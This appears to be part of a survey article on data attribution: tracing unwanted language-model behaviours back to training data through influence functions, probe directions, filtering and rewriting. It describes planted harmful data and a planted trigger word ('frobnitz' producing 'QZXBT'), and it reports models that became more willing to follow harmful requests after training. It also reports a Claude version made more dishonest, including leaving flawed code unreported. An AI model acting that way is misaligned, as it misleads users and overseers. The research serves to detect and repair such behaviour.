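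Other comparisons have detected smaller shares of harmful data by giving up some generality. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.995 for distinguishing harmful from benign fine-tuning when only 5% of the data was harmful. But this method compares a model's weight changes with those of reference models whose fine-tuning data is known, so the auditor needs examples of the kind of harm being tested for. In *CANARY* (2026), a method that tests the model's output for harm detected nothing until harmful medical advice made up 7.5% of the data. It also detected nothing, at any share, when the data gave the model a harmless legal persona. That is reasonable for a test of harm, but it means the method can miss other unexpected changes.

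A fine-tuned model might also be able to describe what it learned. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to report behaviors they acquired in fine-tuning. A correct report would give the auditor a hypothesis in plain words, which is easier to turn into a query than a list of tokens is.

### Turning a named trait into a query

Suppose the auditor suspects a broad trait, such as malice, but has no particular harmful answer to trace. *Concept Influence* replaces the answer with a direction in the model's hidden state that represents the trait, like the persona directions described earlier. If v is that direction and a is the hidden state on a test prompt, the dot product v · a measures how strongly the trait is active. Using this as the query gives

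concept influence of *i* = (gradient of v · a) · H⁻¹gᵢ

This is the ordinary influence function with a different query, and it takes about as much compute. The paper then derives two scores that need less. It first ignores the curvature, as gradient similarity does, and then ignores the part of the remaining gradients that describes how a change in the hidden state passes back to the parameters. This leaves v and the direction in which the hidden state must move to make the training response more likely. That direction is roughly the difference between the hidden states for the training response and for the response the model would have written itself. A final simplification drops the model's own response.

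| Score | What it measures | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect on one particular answer | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept influence | Effect on the strength of the trait | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | How much more the training response shows the trait than the model's own response does | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | How much the training response shows the trait | 57 seconds |

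At these speeds, scoring a million examples would take about 13 days with influence functions, not counting the time to fit the curvature, and 16 hours with the vector filter. An auditor could also save the hidden states from a single pass through the data and compare them with any number of traits.

The simplest score no longer estimates influence, because it gives higher values to text that shows the trait, whether or not the model learned anything from that text. Like a content filter, it would presumably miss the number lists that made a model answer Michael in German.

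The researchers tested all four scores on datasets of bad medical advice, insecure code, mathematical mistakes and malicious opinions, each half harmful and half benign. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ranked the examples, and retrained without the highest-ranked ones. This reduced the trait in every setting, and concept influence always did best. The scores that need less compute worked well when the training data resembled the trait, as with malicious opinions, but on the mathematical mistakes the vector filter sometimes identified none of the harmful examples.

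Concept influence also returned more relevant examples than ordinary influence functions. For an answer that recommended violent revenge and mentioned identity checks and privacy, ordinary influence functions gave high scores to training data about legal terms and tax relief, while concept influence gave high scores to data about crime, oppression and conspiracy theories.

A more realistic test used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2 to 3% are toxic. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. However, the evil score rose only slightly even without filtering, and discarding 95% of the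 data would be impractical when the discarded data teaches things the developer needs.

### Tracing an accidental behavior in preference data

In most of these experiments, the researchers planted the harmful data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Xiao and Aranguri (2026), instead investigates a behavior that appeared by accident when the Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 on preference pairs. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused a request for a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterward, it complied if the request also set a 50-word limit. Both versions refused when the request had no such formatting instruction.

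Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 harmful requests that the earlier version refused and the later one answered. For each request, they subtracted the average hidden state for the refusal from the average for the harmful answer, then averaged these differences to get one direction. They did the same subtraction for the two responses in every training pair and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched that direction. The top pairs included some where the prompt requested a crude comic story with detailed style instructions and a compliant response was labeled as better than a refusal.

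The researchers then changed the dataset in several ways and retrained:

| Change to the 378,000 preference pairs | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all responses from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% |

Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having a language model rate the toxicity of every response. Removing 30,000 pairs using the cheap ranking also led to the largest reduction, although the other two methods did better for the smallest removal tested. At the same rates, having a language model read a million pairs would cost about $1,300, so a developer can easily afford to have every example read, but telling the model what to look for is harder.

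Removing 30,000 pairs, or 8% of the dataset, still left more than a third of the harmful responses, so this behavior did not come from a few rare examples. The investigation also began with a known symptom. To search without one, Xiao and Aranguri took random prompts from real users, calculated how the model's responses had changed, and grouped the prompts by which training pairs matched the change. One group contained harmful requests that the model had started to answer, while others reflected new formatting and longer greetings. They do not claim that this grouping alone would have identified the role of formatting instructions. Random prompts would be even less likely to reveal a backdoor.

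### Confirming a suspect

High scores are a reason to suspect examples, and retraining without those examples tests the suspicion. A fair test compares the result with a separate run that leaves out the same number of random examples, and repeats both runs with several seeds because results near a threshold can vary widely.

If a behavior persists after the suspected examples are removed, those examples may still have contributed to it. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee removed 10% of the documents from an OLMo fine-tuning set, using influence functions, probes and language-model ratings to choose them. For most behaviors, none of these methods did better than random removal. The model told users "Your feelings are valid" just as often as before, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern".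 It probably learned the same supportive manner from many other examples. The methods did work on a test set with planted misaligned examples, where a language model's ratings were the most accurate. One reader who tried to replicate part of the work could not reproduce a baseline measurement, so the exact size of the effects is uncertain.

Rewriting the responses in suspect examples has a stronger effect than deleting the examples. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how models with 1 to 7 billion parameters learn to decline unanswerable questions. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting only the responses shifted the behavior strongly in the intended direction, and more than rewriting random examples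 did.

The regression suggests a possible reason why swapping the labels in OLMo's preference data worked better than removing the pairs. If ten examples share a feature and all have a target of 1, deleting five leaves the feature's weight at 1, because the other five still have a target of 1. Changing the targets of five to 0 lowers the weight to 0.5.

Rewriting the selected examples is therefore a promising way to repair the behavior, but it is poor evidence that they caused it. In the regression, the weight would fall just as far if the developer added ten new examples with a target of 0, which could not have caused the original behavior. Luo and colleagues likewise say that rewriting does not test the effect that influence functions predict. It shows only that intervening on the selected examples is effective.

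Developers have sometimes traced unwanted behavior to an entire dataset. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* notes that in 2025 Anthropic found datasets that caused Claude to hallucinate details from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI. Ye and colleagues describe an ordinary-looking dataset of business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. DeepLearning.AI's article *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward* reports that Anthropic left that training out of the next version.

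Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model is markedly more honest when working as an agent, including being much less likely to leave flawed code unreported. This fits the diagnosis, but comparing two released models is not a controlled removal test, because other parts of their training presumably differed too.

### When the model writes its own training data

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests attribution on rollouts, the responses a model writes during reinforcement learning. The test, released as BehaviorTrace, uses a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a planted behavior. The model first trained on ten examples that paired the nonsense word "frobnitz" in the prompt with "QZXBT" in the response. It then went through 1,000 steps of GRPO, which generates several responses to each prompt and strengthens those that score above the group's average.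 During the first 200 steps, about half of the rollouts containing "QZXBT" received a bonus, and an attribution method should be able to find the ones that did.

In an earlier, very similar setup, Nautiyal had confirmed that such rollouts mattered. Retraining without them lowered the rate of the behavior by 15 to 35 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect.

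Gradient-based methods found the boosted rollouts at more than four times the rate of chance, but ranking by gradient size alone, with no query, did about as well. GRPO learns only from differences in score within a group, so a group whose responses all score the same contributes no gradient. The bonus created differences in score. The methods had mostly identified the steps at which the model learned anything, and among those steps none of the methods did much better than chance. Part of the reason is that the test recorded only one gradient for each step, shared by all its rollouts.

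Nautiyal then took new responses from saved copies of the models and calculated a separate gradient for each. After an adjustment for how fluent each response was, the direction of the gradient identified the behavior with AUCs of 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in three training runs. Gradient size alone had AUCs of 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74. With another batch of responses from the second model, the AUC for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53. An auditor who did only one run could have reached a very different conclusion depending on which run it was.

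The gradient at the nonsense word gave a more consistent signal. In all three runs, it pointed in a similar direction to a query built from places where the model had used the word. It was either unrelated or opposite to a query that put the word at the start of a reply, where the model did not normally use it. This suggests scoring individual tokens and building queries from real responses, although the evidence comes from one nonsense word in a small model.

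OpenAI explained its models' goblin metaphors without having to score individual rollouts. The investigation began when a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal habits. The check showed that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 2.75 times as often as it had before GPT-5.1. Later, OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to compare rollouts that mentioned the creatures with rollouts from the same task that did not. The comparison pointed to the reward for the "Nerdy" personality. A training run has far fewer reward signals than rollouts, so once somebody has named a habit, a practical first step is to check whether any reward signal favors it.

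The habit could also spread between kinds of training data because, as OpenAI explains, developers can reuse a model's rollouts as demonstrations, which makes the model more likely to repeat the same words. A search of GPT-5.5's demonstrations found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of the training data. If it had only deleted the demonstrations, the reward would still have been there to produce more.
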